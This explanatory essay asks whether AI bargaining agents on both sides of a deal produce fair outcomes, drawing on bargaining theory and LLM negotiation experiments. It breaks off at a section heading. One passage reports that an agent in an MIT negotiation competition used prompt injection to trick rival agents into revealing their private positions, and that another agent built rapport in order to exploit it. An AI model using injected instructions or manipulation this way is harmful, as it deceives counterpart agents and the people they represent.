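# Do bargaining agents on both sides of a deal converge to fair outcomes?

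## What does it mean for two bargaining agents to reach a fair deal?

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms, most often its price. People have long had estate agents, lawyers and union officials bargain for them. In the last few years, firms and researchers have begun using AI systems for this, built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems can write to the other side, make and reject offers, and close a deal, with or without a person watching.

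A supermarket chain with a bargaining agent will probably pay a farmer less for carrots if the farmer doesn't have one. The farmer could use an agent too, but whether that makes the deal fair depends on which of the farmer's disadvantages the agent removes and on how we define "fair".

### The bicycle

Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a used bicycle, a buyer will pay up to $100, and each has an AI system bargain for them. The seller and the buyer are the *principals*, the people or firms on whose behalf someone else bargains, and the AI systems are their *agents*. The least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay, here $60 and $100, are their *reservation prices*. Usually neither agent knows the other side's reservation price.

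Any price between the two limits leaves both principals better off than no sale. The $40 between the limits is the *gains from trade*, the total value the deal creates for the two sides. The price only determines how they divide it. At $70 the seller gains $10 and the buyer $30, so their *surplus shares* are a quarter and three quarters. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions for experiments in which language models haggle over single items. The experiments also include cases where no deal should happen. If the seller's limit were $110, for example, no price would suit both sides, and both agents should walk away.

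The *balance score* measures how evenly a price divides the gains. It is four times the product of the two surplus shares, so at $70 it is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.75.

| Price | Seller's share | Buyer's share | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $66 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| $72 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| $80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $99 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| No deal | none | none | 0 |

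The formula comes from *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), which gives it as 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², or equivalently 4p(1 − p), where p is one side's share. It is lenient near an even split. One side can take three times as much as the other and the deal still scores 0.75, so a score of 0.8 or 0.9 can still come from a clearly uneven split. The score drops quickly as the split becomes more extreme, and it reaches zero when one side takes everything. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how to score such deals, takes that zero score as an axiom and treats the fairness of the split separately from the size of the gains.

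It is not obvious that a failed negotiation should score zero for fairness, because two people who part without a sale both gain nothing, which is a kind of equal split. *Sequential LLM Release* gives players 0 for fairness when they fail to divide a fixed sum, but gives a buyer and seller 1 when they fail to trade. For the bicycle, zero makes more sense, because the buyer and seller could have split $40 and got none of it.

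It still helps to track failure separately, using the *deal rate*, the fraction of negotiations with gains from trade that end in agreement. But a higher deal rate can come with much less balanced deals. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), an experiment on what AI bargainers should know about each other, full disclosure raised the deal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 70% to 93.3% when the agents had four messages to reach a deal. Among the deals struck, the average score on a closely related measure of balance fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

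The last term is the *outside option*, what a side can get elsewhere if it leaves the negotiation. So far neither principal has had one. If a shop sells an equally good bicycle for $84, the buyer, who values a bicycle at $100, can gain $16 by buying there, so the buyer's agent can refuse any price above $84. This worsens the seller's prospects, even though the bicycle and the agents' skill haven't changed.

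### The claim, and who has made it

The strongest case for agents on both sides starts from the fact that many deals are lopsided because one side is better at bargaining. A landlord lets flats every month, while a tenant looks for one every few years, in a hurry, after work. Backus and colleagues' 2020 study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which Bergemann and colleagues cite, found that more patient buyers paid less and that experienced players took more of the surplus. Software can supply both experience and stamina, and copying it costs almost nothing. If every principal had an equally good agent, the argument goes, the landlord's advantage would disappear. The deal would then depend only on what the flat is worth to each side, and neither could get more than half of the surplus.

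The last step is the one to watch. Most of the people behind this line of thought did not take it.

This line of thought starts with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952), whose chapter on "countervailing power" he reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Economists had taught that competition protects customers, because a mill owner who overcharges loses them to another mill. By the middle of the century a few giant firms dominated many American industries, and by the textbook reasoning they should have been exploiting everyone. Galbraith thought that the restraint now came from the people these firms bought from and sold to. A firm with the power to overcharge or underpay gives those people a reason to organise, and excess profits to seek a share of. Steel companies that worked men twelve hours a day into the early 1920s ended up facing a steelworkers'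 union. Grocery manufacturers ended up facing chain stores, whose buyers could threaten to take a huge order elsewhere or to produce the goods themselves.

In this story, the chain store bargains with the soap manufacturer on the shopper's behalf. Galbraith argued that retailers pass on the discounts they win because they constantly risk losing customers to cheaper rivals. A store without rivals could win the same discount and keep it. Galbraith also admitted that the mechanism fails when demand is strong, because a seller with plenty of customers has no need to give way to any one of them. Similarly, a strong negotiator does little for a bicycle buyer whom the seller can easily replace.

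Van Loo (2026), a legal scholar at the Wharton School, points out that New Deal legislation strengthened third-party help for workers, through unions, and for investors, through stockbrokers, but not for consumers. In Van Loo's account, U.S. states and particular sectors are only now starting to cultivate private helpers for consumers.

Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) proposed in *Algorithmic Consumers* that the helper could be a program. The program detects that the pet food is running low, searches the market, negotiates and pays. It compares far more offers than a person would, and it doesn't buy the chocolate beside the till on impulse. It can also pool many shoppers into one large virtual buyer. The supplier then has a customer too large to lose, and can no longer tell which shoppers in the pool would have paid more. For the bicycle buyer, the search might find the shop with the $84 bicycle,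 and the pooling might hide that this buyer would have paid up to $100.

Small consumers stand to gain the most from this, since they start with the least power. But Gal and Elkin-Koren cautioned that how much of the gain reaches them depends on the market power of whoever supplies the program, which is the point Galbraith made about the chain store. They also predicted that once sellers used algorithms too, the two sides would race to find each other's weaknesses in an "algorithm war" whose winner would take the larger share, which gives little reason to expect parity.

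Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) come closest to the present claim in *The Coasean Singularity?*. The title alludes to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of making deals explains much of how firms and markets are organised. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could push that cost close to zero and, by drawing on the experience of millions of transactions, give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". This matters most to someone who buys a house once a decade from people who sell them every day. They add that human bargainers settle partly because their time is valuable, whereas agents are limited by computing power. An agent can start negotiating over a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and keep many other negotiations open meanwhile.

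Shahidi and colleagues say that more efficient markets do not settle who gets the gains, so an even split is not guaranteed. They recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences, but those differences largely remained.

Today's advocates of deals between agents also see this difficulty. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) collects some of their proposals. Krier (2025) suggests baseline services, while Kapoor and colleagues (2025) and Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. Both proposals imply that having an agent is not enough to ensure a fair deal. Early evidence supports this. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran buyers' and sellers' agents against each other and concluded that this is "naturally an imbalanced game", in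 which users of weaker agents lose money to users of stronger ones.

Equally strong agents can still fail to reach a deal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, start from an old result in bargaining theory, that it often helps to send a representative who is less desperate for a deal than you are. There are limits to how stubborn a human representative you can hire, but in theory you can make a software agent as stubborn as you like. If both sides choose stubborn agents, they may lose the gains from trade. For example, if the seller tells their agent never to go below $90 and the buyer tells theirs never to go above $70, the agents are perfectly matched but the bicycle goes unsold.

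### Four ways for two sides to be equal

"Both sides have an agent" can describe very different situations, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from running them together.

*Equal access* means only that each principal has some agent. Giving every principal an agent guarantees only this kind of equality.

*Equal skill* means the two agents bargain equally well. The easiest way to arrange this is to have two copies of one model negotiate with each other. Different models, even leading ones, do not bargain the same way. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five of them, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every other. High opening demands followed by measured concessions were associated with the largest surplus shares and the highest deal rates. The model that conceded quickly had the smallest surplus share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer.

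With *equal information*, each agent knows as much about the other side as the other side knows about it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) controls this experimentally by varying which agent knows the other's reservation price. Suppose the seller's agent learns that the buyer would pay up to $100. It can hold out for $95, and an equally skilled buyer's agent that doesn't know the seller would accept $60 will find that hard to resist. Skill and information can affect each other, though. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a negotiation competition at MIT in which one successful agent used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages to trick opponents into revealing their private positions.

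*Equal bargaining position* covers the differences that can remain when the agents are identical and know the same things. These include outside options and *patience*, which economists write as a discount factor. A factor of 0.9 means that a deal one round later is worth 90% of the same deal now. They also include *commitment*, a credible promise not to move from a demand, and the order of play. In *Who Should Know What?*, an agent that moved second could get less than its uninformed opponent even when it had exact information.

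An agent can supply negotiating skill and may find useful information, but it is harder for it to improve a seller's bargaining position. Even if the agent could wait indefinitely, a seller who needs rent money by Friday cannot, and the seller's patience is what matters once the buyer learns of the deadline. The agent can also look for a second buyer, but there may not be one.

### Five ways for a deal to be fair

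The simplest idea of fairness is the *equal split*, which puts the bicycle at $80, halfway between the two limits. *Used Car Salesbots?* uses this midpoint as its benchmark, a choice with support in bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that the only rule meeting them all is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. When a failed negotiation leaves both with nothing and each dollar counts the same to either side, that deal is the midpoint. One of Nash's conditions, as *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* explains it, is that a fair solution should give both sides the same if the situation is symmetric. Symmetry here depends on what each side would have without a deal and what deals are open to them, not on whether the agents are identical.

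When the shop is available again, Nash's rule gives a different price. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) describes the rule with outside options, where each side first gets the value of its own outside option and then half of whatever remains. The buyer's outside option is worth $16 and the seller's is worth nothing, which leaves $24 of the $40, or $12 each. Under this *split that reflects outside options*, the buyer ends up with $28, the seller with $12, and the price is $72.

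Whether $72 is fairer than $80 depends on what each side's gain is measured against. In the table above, $80 scores a perfect 1 and $72 scores 0.84. But *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for AI agents, counts only what each side gains beyond its best alternative to the deal. That leaves $24 to divide. A price of $72 divides it equally, while a price of $80 gives the buyer $4 and the seller $20, which lowers the $80 deal's balance score to 0.56.

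The buyer can argue that the shop is a real alternative, and that nobody should have to share a gain they could have had without the seller's help. The seller can answer that outside options very often reflect resources, since a rich buyer can afford to travel, wait or buy new. A rule that rewards good alternatives will therefore carry existing inequality into the price. Both arguments have some merit, and bargaining skill can't settle the disagreement.

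A much weaker standard, which economists call individual rationality, requires only that no one goes past their limit. Without the shop, every price from $60 to $100 meets it, including $99. Agents can fail to meet even this standard. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought it for $900 because that was a discount from about $1,000. Bergemann and colleagues also found frontier models accepting deals that left their side worse off than no deal at all.

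*Fair procedure* concerns the rules of the negotiation, not the price. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* requires that all agents play by the same rules and that none has a special role. Suppose, again with no shop, that a coin toss decides which agent may make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The two sides are in the same position before the toss, but afterwards the bicycle may well sell for $99 or $61, with a balance score of about 0.10 either way. An unfair procedure can also lead to a balanced price. An agent that secretly read the other side's instructions might settle at $80, and most people would still feel that something had gone wrong.

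Finally, a deal may be fair if *both principals call it fair*. This is probably the standard people use most in daily life, but they can easily be satisfied for bad reasons. A seller who expected $62 and gets $66 may be delighted with 15% of the gains because she never heard of the $100. Charm can also make a deal seem fair. In the MIT competition that PYMNTS describes, an agent called "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport first and then use whatever it learned by listening to claim value for itself. It did well at making deals and satisfying its counterparts. Those counterparts were other AI agents, so we don't know how their principals would have felt about the terms.

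### Where agents already bargain

In business, large buyers have been the first to use bargaining agents. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding contracts with suppliers, in volumes that no human team could handle. Some suppliers may use agents too, but the report describes only the buyers'. If the suppliers mostly negotiate without agents, they are in a similar position to the farmer dealing with the supermarket.

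Buyers and sellers both use software in online shopping, but the two programs don't haggle. The seller's program sets a price, and the buyer's program accepts it or searches elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents can already search shops and buy things for people, if imperfectly. Sellers have used pricing algorithms for years. Gal and Elkin-Koren recall that Uber's algorithm charged a New York mother $415 during a snowstorm in 2013 for driving two children to nearby events. The shopper's agent also doesn't always belong to the shopper. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish the "bring-your-own" agent, which a customer uses across different sites, from the "bowling-shoe" agent, which the marketplace lends to customers and which may steer them towards choices that benefit the marketplace.

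The infrastructure for real bargaining between agents is partly in place. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let an agent reach a service, pay for it, and prove its identity and record. It marks the question of who gets something when many agents want it as "Not yet answered". Most evidence on bargaining between agents therefore comes from experiments. The MIT competition alone ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from over 40 countries.

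## Would two equally skilled, fully informed bargainers split the gains equally?

Two equally skilled, fully informed bargainers would split the gains equally if they did not differ in any other way. Since 1950, economists have studied the ideal case of two bargainers who make no mistakes and know everything relevant about each other. This case shows the most that bargaining skill can do for fairness, because a better negotiator cannot remove an unequal split that remains when both sides already bargain perfectly.

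### Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed that both sides are highly rational, fully know each other's preferences, and are "equal in bargaining skill". His conditions, which economists call axioms, concern only the settlement, not the offers leading to it.

The first axiom is efficiency, which means the two sides never settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both. The second is symmetry, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. It requires the two sides to gain equally in a symmetric situation. The third is scale invariance, so the deal doesn't change when we measure one side's gains in different units. The last is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the two sides would pick a certain deal from a list, they should still pick it when some of the other deals are removed.

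The only rule that meets all of these is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains. Each side's gain is its improvement over its *disagreement point*, which is what it would have if the talks failed. For the $60 seller and the $100 buyer, the product at price p is (p − 60) × (100 − p). It is 300 at both $70 and $90, and reaches its maximum of 400 at $80. The balance score is this product, rescaled so that its maximum is 1.

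For the bicycle, efficiency and symmetry are enough. The two sides can divide the $40 any way they like, so the problem looks the same from either side, and each gets $20. The other two axioms extend the rule to lopsided problems. Nash's proof changes the units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side exactly one unit. No available deal then gives the two sides more than two units in total, so all the deals fit inside a larger, symmetric set. In that set, one unit each is the only efficient and symmetric choice. By the last axiom, it remains the choice when the extra deals are removed.

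Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, has a more intuitive explanation of why equal bargainers split the gains evenly. Whoever is getting the bigger share has more to lose if the talks break down, so they have less reason to be tough.

However, Nash measured gains in utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person, which also reflects how that person feels about risk. In his example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a ball, a pen and other small goods without money, and the rule leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. Since the units are arbitrary, these numbers don't show who did better. Nash got "the same money profit" for both sides only by adding money to the example and assuming that each side's utility rises in proportion to the dollars it gains.

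That assumption often fails when one principal is poorer than the other. Suppose the seller badly needs this sale, and would be as happy with a certain gain of $10 as with an even chance of gaining $40 or nothing. If the seller's utility is the square root of the dollars gained, which fits that preference, Nash's rule gives a price of $73.33, so the seller gets a third of the gains and the buyer two thirds. The seller gets less because they are more afraid of losing the deal, even though their agent bargained perfectly.

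### An alternative to Nash's rule

The last of Nash's axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, has always been the most controversial. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with a monotonicity axiom and showed that the new set of axioms also leads to a single solution. Suppose the buyer's maximum possible gain stays the same, but at each level of the buyer's gain, the seller can now get no more than before. Under the monotonicity axiom, this change should not leave the seller better off, but under Nash's rule it can.

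Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For the bicycle, the price is still $80, because each side could have gained at most the full $40. But suppose the marketplace caps the price of used bicycles at $84. The seller can now gain at most $24, while the buyer can still gain up to $40. Nash's rule leaves the price at $80, because the cap removed only deals that nobody was going to choose. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lowers it to $75, where the seller gains $15 of a possible $24 and the buyer gains $25 of a possible $40, which is 62.5% for each.

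It is hard to say which price is fairer. The cap ruled out some outcomes the seller could have hoped for, but it didn't make the $80 deal any harder to reach. Two reasonable definitions of a fair settlement therefore give prices $5 apart, even though the agents' skill and information are the same in both cases.

### Taking turns

Neither rule describes how the two sides reach a price. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed a model that does, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains it in a survey of the field. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. This can continue indefinitely, but each round of delay makes the gains worth less to both sides, especially the less patient one.

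Bluffs have no effect in this model. The seller's agent may announce that $95 is its final price, but the buyer's agent will ignore this unless the seller would rather lose the sale than go lower. If an agent were unable to lower its price, the game would be different.

The side that hears an offer can refuse it and become the proposer in the next round. It will therefore accept any offer worth at least as much to it as that. The proposer offers exactly this amount and keeps the rest. Let x be the share that the first proposer keeps, y the share that the other side would keep if it were proposing, and d1 and d2 the patience of the first proposer and the other side. Then:

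1 − x = d2 × y

1 − y = d1 × x

Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Fully rational bargainers work this out in advance, so they agree on the first offer and nobody actually waits.

Rubinstein also proved that no other outcome is possible. Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a shorter proof, which is easy to follow when both sides have the same patience, d. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer could get in any outcome that doesn't rely on empty threats. The side that refuses an offer can get at most d × M, so the proposer is sure of at least 1 − d × M. The refusing side is also sure of at least d × m, so the proposer can get at most 1 − d × m. The gap between M and m is therefore no larger than d times itself, and since d is less than 1, the gap must be zero.

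The formula gives these prices for the bicycle:

| Seller's patience | Buyer's patience | Who proposes first | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Seller | 53% | $81.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Buyer | 47% | $78.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Seller | 83% | $93.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Buyer | 79% | $91.67 |

Going first is worth about $2 here. Being the more patient side is worth about $12.

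Software reduces the advantage of going first but not the advantage of being more patient. Binmore and colleagues explain that as the time between offers shrinks, it stops mattering who goes first, and equally patient bargainers split the gains in half. But suppose the seller loses 1% of the value of a deal with each day of delay and the buyer loses 4%. With nearly instant offers, the seller gets about four fifths of the gains, and the price is about $92. Faster offers reduce what both sides lose in each round, but the buyer still loses four times as much as the seller from any delay.

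The result is even more extreme if each round costs a fixed amount of money. Say a round costs the seller $1 and the buyer $2. If the seller proposes first, the seller gets the entire $40. If the buyer proposes first, the buyer gets $1 and the seller gets the rest. The $1 difference in cost therefore gives the seller at least nearly all the gains, whoever proposes first. Real bargainers would probably not follow this result exactly. But fees for each message or minute of computing are fixed costs of this kind, so small differences in them could have large effects.

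According to the survey, if money comes only in whole cents and both sides are patient enough between rounds, any split can be an equilibrium. For a single dollar, "patient enough" means a discount factor above 0.99. For the bicycle's $40, it means one above 0.99975, which agents that answer each other within a second would easily exceed. Binmore and colleagues thought this case would not usually arise, but it might with very fast software agents, and then the model no longer predicts any particular price.

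### When the seller has another offer

Now suppose a second buyer has offered the seller $75. Economists often treat such an offer as the disagreement point in Nash's rule. The seller's gain is then only the amount she receives above $75, so the two sides have $25 to share and the price is $87.50.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called this treatment naive. Without the second buyer, two equally patient agents who exchange offers quickly would settle at $80. If the seller's agent threatens to leave for $75, the buyer's agent can ignore the threat, because leaving would cost the seller $5, and the price stays at $80. If the second buyer had offered $85, the threat would be credible, and the first buyer would have to match that offer but not exceed it. Under this *outside option principle*, an outside option affects the price only if it is better than what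 its owner would get by staying.

| Second buyer's offer | Price if the offer is the disagreement point | Price under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $80 |
| $75 | $87.50 | $80 |
| $85 | $92.50 | $85 |
| $95 | $97.50 | $95 |

The principle also applies to the buyer. The shop's $84 bicycle brought the price down to $72 when it served as the disagreement point, but now it makes no difference, because a buyer who gains $20 from the seller won't leave to gain $16 at the shop.

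The right treatment depends on how the seller would come to take the $75. If the seller would have to choose to walk away, the outside option principle applies. But the talks might instead end against both sides' wishes, for example because the marketplace sometimes closes listings without warning, and the seller would then have to sell to the second buyer. In that case the risk of a breakdown pushes the two sides to agree, and a seller with $75 waiting has less to lose from a breakdown. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed both impatience and the risk of breakdown as reasons to settle. As either becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, but the disagreement point depends on which reason applies. When it is the risk of breakdown, the disagreement point is what each side gets after a breakdown, and the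 price is $87.50.

Income during the talks also counts towards the disagreement point. In a wage dispute, the relevant income is what the workers and the firm each receive during the strike, not what they could get by parting for good. Similarly, if a seller can rent out the bicycle while the agents negotiate, that rent counts.

The split also depends on when each side may leave. The outside option principle assumes that an agent can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared this arrangement, called a "bazaar", with a "high-tech market", where the proposer can also leave as soon as the other side refuses. In theory, the first proposer gets much more in the high-tech market because it can make its offer sound like an ultimatum. Sloof's experiment broadly supported this prediction. Software agents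 that can end a conversation at any moment are probably closer to the high-tech market, so the rules on who may end it, and when, could affect the price more than a better model would.

### People split more evenly than the theory predicts

The theory does well when neither side has much of an advantage. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, had students in Oslo take turns proposing how to divide 80 units of experimental money, which shrank by 10% after each refusal. A student who had just received an offer could instead walk away with a payment of 20 or 60 units. When both students had the smaller payment, the responder got 47% or 48% on average, and Rubinstein's formula gives 47%. Responders with the larger payment got between 70% and 75%, close to the 75% they could have had by leaving. The pattern was similar when the researchers left out games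 in which someone walked away.

The theory did much worse when only the proposer had the larger payment. It predicted that the responder would get about 25%, because the proposer could credibly threaten to refuse anything less generous in the next round. Proposers didn't use most of this advantage, and responders averaged 42% when the students had earned their payments in a contest and 52% when the payments were random.

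*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) found an even stronger tendency towards equal splits. Pairs of people in Paris and Tokyo had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. They could chat, make offers in any order, and see what any split would earn each of them. When their positions were identical, 86% of the pairs in Paris and 93% in Tokyo divided the hens equally, as Nash's symmetry axiom requires.

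The researchers then gave some participants hens that laid more eggs, or more hens to keep if the talks failed. Equal earnings remained the most common agreement. In two of the twelve set-ups, more than half of the agreements left someone with less than they would have had without a deal. When talks failed, it was mostly because the side with the worse alternative refused to earn less than the other. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both predicted the results poorly. The rule that fit best on average splits the money equally unless one side would do better by leaving, in which case that side gets exactly what it could have had elsewhere. For the bicycle, this rule gives the same prices as the outside option principle.

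People might feel they have no right to use an advantage the experimenter simply handed them. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn the amount they would receive if the talks failed. About a quarter of the time, one side had earned more than half of the total, and so would have received less from an equal split than from no deal. Participants still took less advantage of their position than the theory predicts.

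Human bargainers often take less than they could, which protects whoever is in the weaker position. Two agents that follow bargaining theory more closely would avoid human errors but also lose this restraint, so deals could become less equal than they are now. That weakens the case for giving both sides an agent. However, language models learned from human writing and may have picked up the habit of splitting things equally.

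### Can an unequal split still be fair?

Both agents were perfect bargainers in all the bicycle examples, but the seller's share ranged from a third of the gains to all of them. Equal skill prevents inequality caused by one agent negotiating better than the other, but other differences between the principals, such as how long they can wait or how badly they need the deal, still affect the price. The theory therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually make for having agents on both sides.

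A defender of these deals can reply that $93.33 may be a fair price for the bicycle. Neither side tricked the other, both knew all the facts, and both followed the same rules. Only the seller could wait, and in most markets people pay to get things sooner. Nash wrote that rational bargainers might agree on his solution as "fair bargains".

The reply has some force, but it takes the two sides' starting positions as given. A patience of 0.80 can describe a wealthy buyer who wants to go cycling this weekend, or a poor buyer who needs the bicycle to get to a new job on Monday and can't afford to miss a shift. The formula gives both of them the same price. We might say that the first buyer is paying for convenience, while the second is paying extra because they are poor. Binmore and colleagues wrote that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to the question of what a just agreement is.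 To call the second buyer's price fair, we would need an argument from outside bargaining theory that it is fair for one side to be able to wait when the other can't.

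## Do two copies of the same AI model split the gains equally?

Some do, but most don't. In one 2026 tournament, when the buyer and seller used copies of the same model, the seller got between 51% and 70% of the gains, depending on the model. In another 2026 experiment, copies of some models split the gains almost evenly, but with another model, the seller's copy got almost 99% when it made the first offer.

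Bargaining between two copies of the same model is the cleanest test of the claim that agents on both sides make deals fair, because neither principal has a better model. The two sides may still differ in skill, since one copy sells and the other buys, and a model may be better at selling than at buying.

### A tournament of five models

Bergemann and colleagues tested five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3. Each model sold to all five, including a copy of itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Every pairing haggled over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of those items, and the shares and deal rates below cover only those 400.

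The seller posted a price, the buyer answered, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. The agents could write anything to each other, but only formal offers were binding. Each agent knew its own reservation price but not the other side's, and it could look up the item's past high and low prices. All five models received the same bargaining advice, which included opening with an aggressive offer and making smaller and smaller concessions.

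Here is what happened when one model played both sides, with each split converted into a price for the bicycle, between $60 and $100:

| Model on both sides | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Bicycle price | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5% | 51.5% | $80.60 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.9% | 61.1% | $84.44 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 63.4% | $85.36 | 96.5% |
| o3 | 32.3% | 67.7% | $87.08 | 99.3% |
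| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.8% | 70.2% | $88.08 | 89.0% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 came close to an even split. With o3 on both sides, the seller got twice as much as the buyer.

The averages against all five opponents show how good each model was in each role:

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
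| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Every model did better as a seller than as a buyer. Even o3, the best buyer of the five, averaged less than half of the gains when buying. Better bargainers didn't split the gains more equally. o3 and the weakest buyer both reached lopsided deals with their own copies, while DeepSeek-V3, the weakest seller, reached the most equal ones.

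### Open high, then come down fast

As a seller, o3 stood out for its opening price. On average it first asked for 3.04 times its reservation price, while the other four models asked for about twice theirs. For the bicycle, that means an opening price of about $182, compared with $118 to $128 for the others.

o3 then came down quickly. In each round it gave up, on average, 55% of the distance between its asking price and its reservation price, which was more than any other seller. At that rate its price for the bicycle would fall from $182 to $115 and then to $85. GPT-4.1 opened at 2.07 times its reservation price and gave up 52% of the distance each round, so its price would go from $124 to $91 and then to $75. After two concessions that look equally generous, o3 is still asking $10 more.

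o3 still had the highest deal rate in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a different approach as a seller. It opened at an ordinary price and conceded slowly, which won it 72.6% of the gains but gave it the lowest deal rate of any seller.

Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's method as price discrimination, charging different buyers different prices according to how much each will pay. As a seller, o3 started high and came down in steps, so it could stop wherever the buyer gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, kept 11.6% of the gains against o3, the worst result for any buyer, while a copy of o3 kept 32.3%. The best result for a buyer was 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. In the bicycle example, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay $95.36 when buying from o3, and o3 would pay $75.28 when buying from DeepSeek-V3.

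Equal skill did protect principals from the worst mistakes. In the 200 cases where no price suited both sides, o3 as the buyer never got a copy of itself to sell at a loss, but it got GPT-4.1 to do so 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time.

### Is it better to sell, or to speak first?

The seller always posted the first price in this tournament, so we can't tell from the results whether models are better at selling or just benefit from going first.

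*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five scored higher as sellers than as buyers, both against their own copies and against each other. The 111 tasks ranged from buying used smartphones to buying a whole business, and some involved several buyers, sellers or products. The buyer's agent wrote first in every round.

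Each agent earned 45 points for any deal within both sides' limits and up to 55 more for its share of the gains, with a small deduction for slower deals. GPT-5.2's copies scored 81.1 as sellers and 58.5 as buyers. Subtracting the fixed 45 points from each score gives a roughly 70–30 split of the gains in the seller's favor. For Claude Opus 4.5, the split is closer to 60–40.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' training text may contain more persuasive selling than shrewd buying. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they ran each task only once per model. The buyers also may not have named the first price, even though they wrote first. In the paper's example conversation, the buyer begins by mentioning that the jacket is on sale for $140, so the bargaining started from the seller's price.

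Equally skilled agents can also both bargain badly. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B reached a deal in only 51.4% of tasks. In nearly half of their failures, the buyer's and seller's prices had come within five units of each other before time ran out.

An earlier experiment found a smaller advantage for sellers. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle, with the seller always going first. When neither agent knew the other's limit, they struck about 92% of the deals that could benefit both sides. Prices differed from the midpoint by an average of 8.7% of the gains, or about $3.50 for the bicycle.

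When both agents knew both limits, the seller's share of the gains grew to about 63%, or 78% if the researchers also told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close quickly. The bicycle would cost about $85 in the first case and $91 in the second. Deng and colleagues used Rubinstein's formula to estimate from these shares how patient the agents seemed to be, and got discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28.

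I think the match with theory is weak evidence, because the agents were never given a discount factor, and the formula can fit any seller's share between 50% and 100% if you choose the right one. The better evidence is that the seller's share stayed roughly constant as the gains grew, as the formula predicts, at least once the gains reached $1,000.

The seller's advantage disappeared in a further test with hurried agents, where only the buyer knew both limits. Deng and colleagues recognised that a price near the midpoint could mean both agents were equally weak, although they took the conversations as evidence of real skill.

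### Changing who starts

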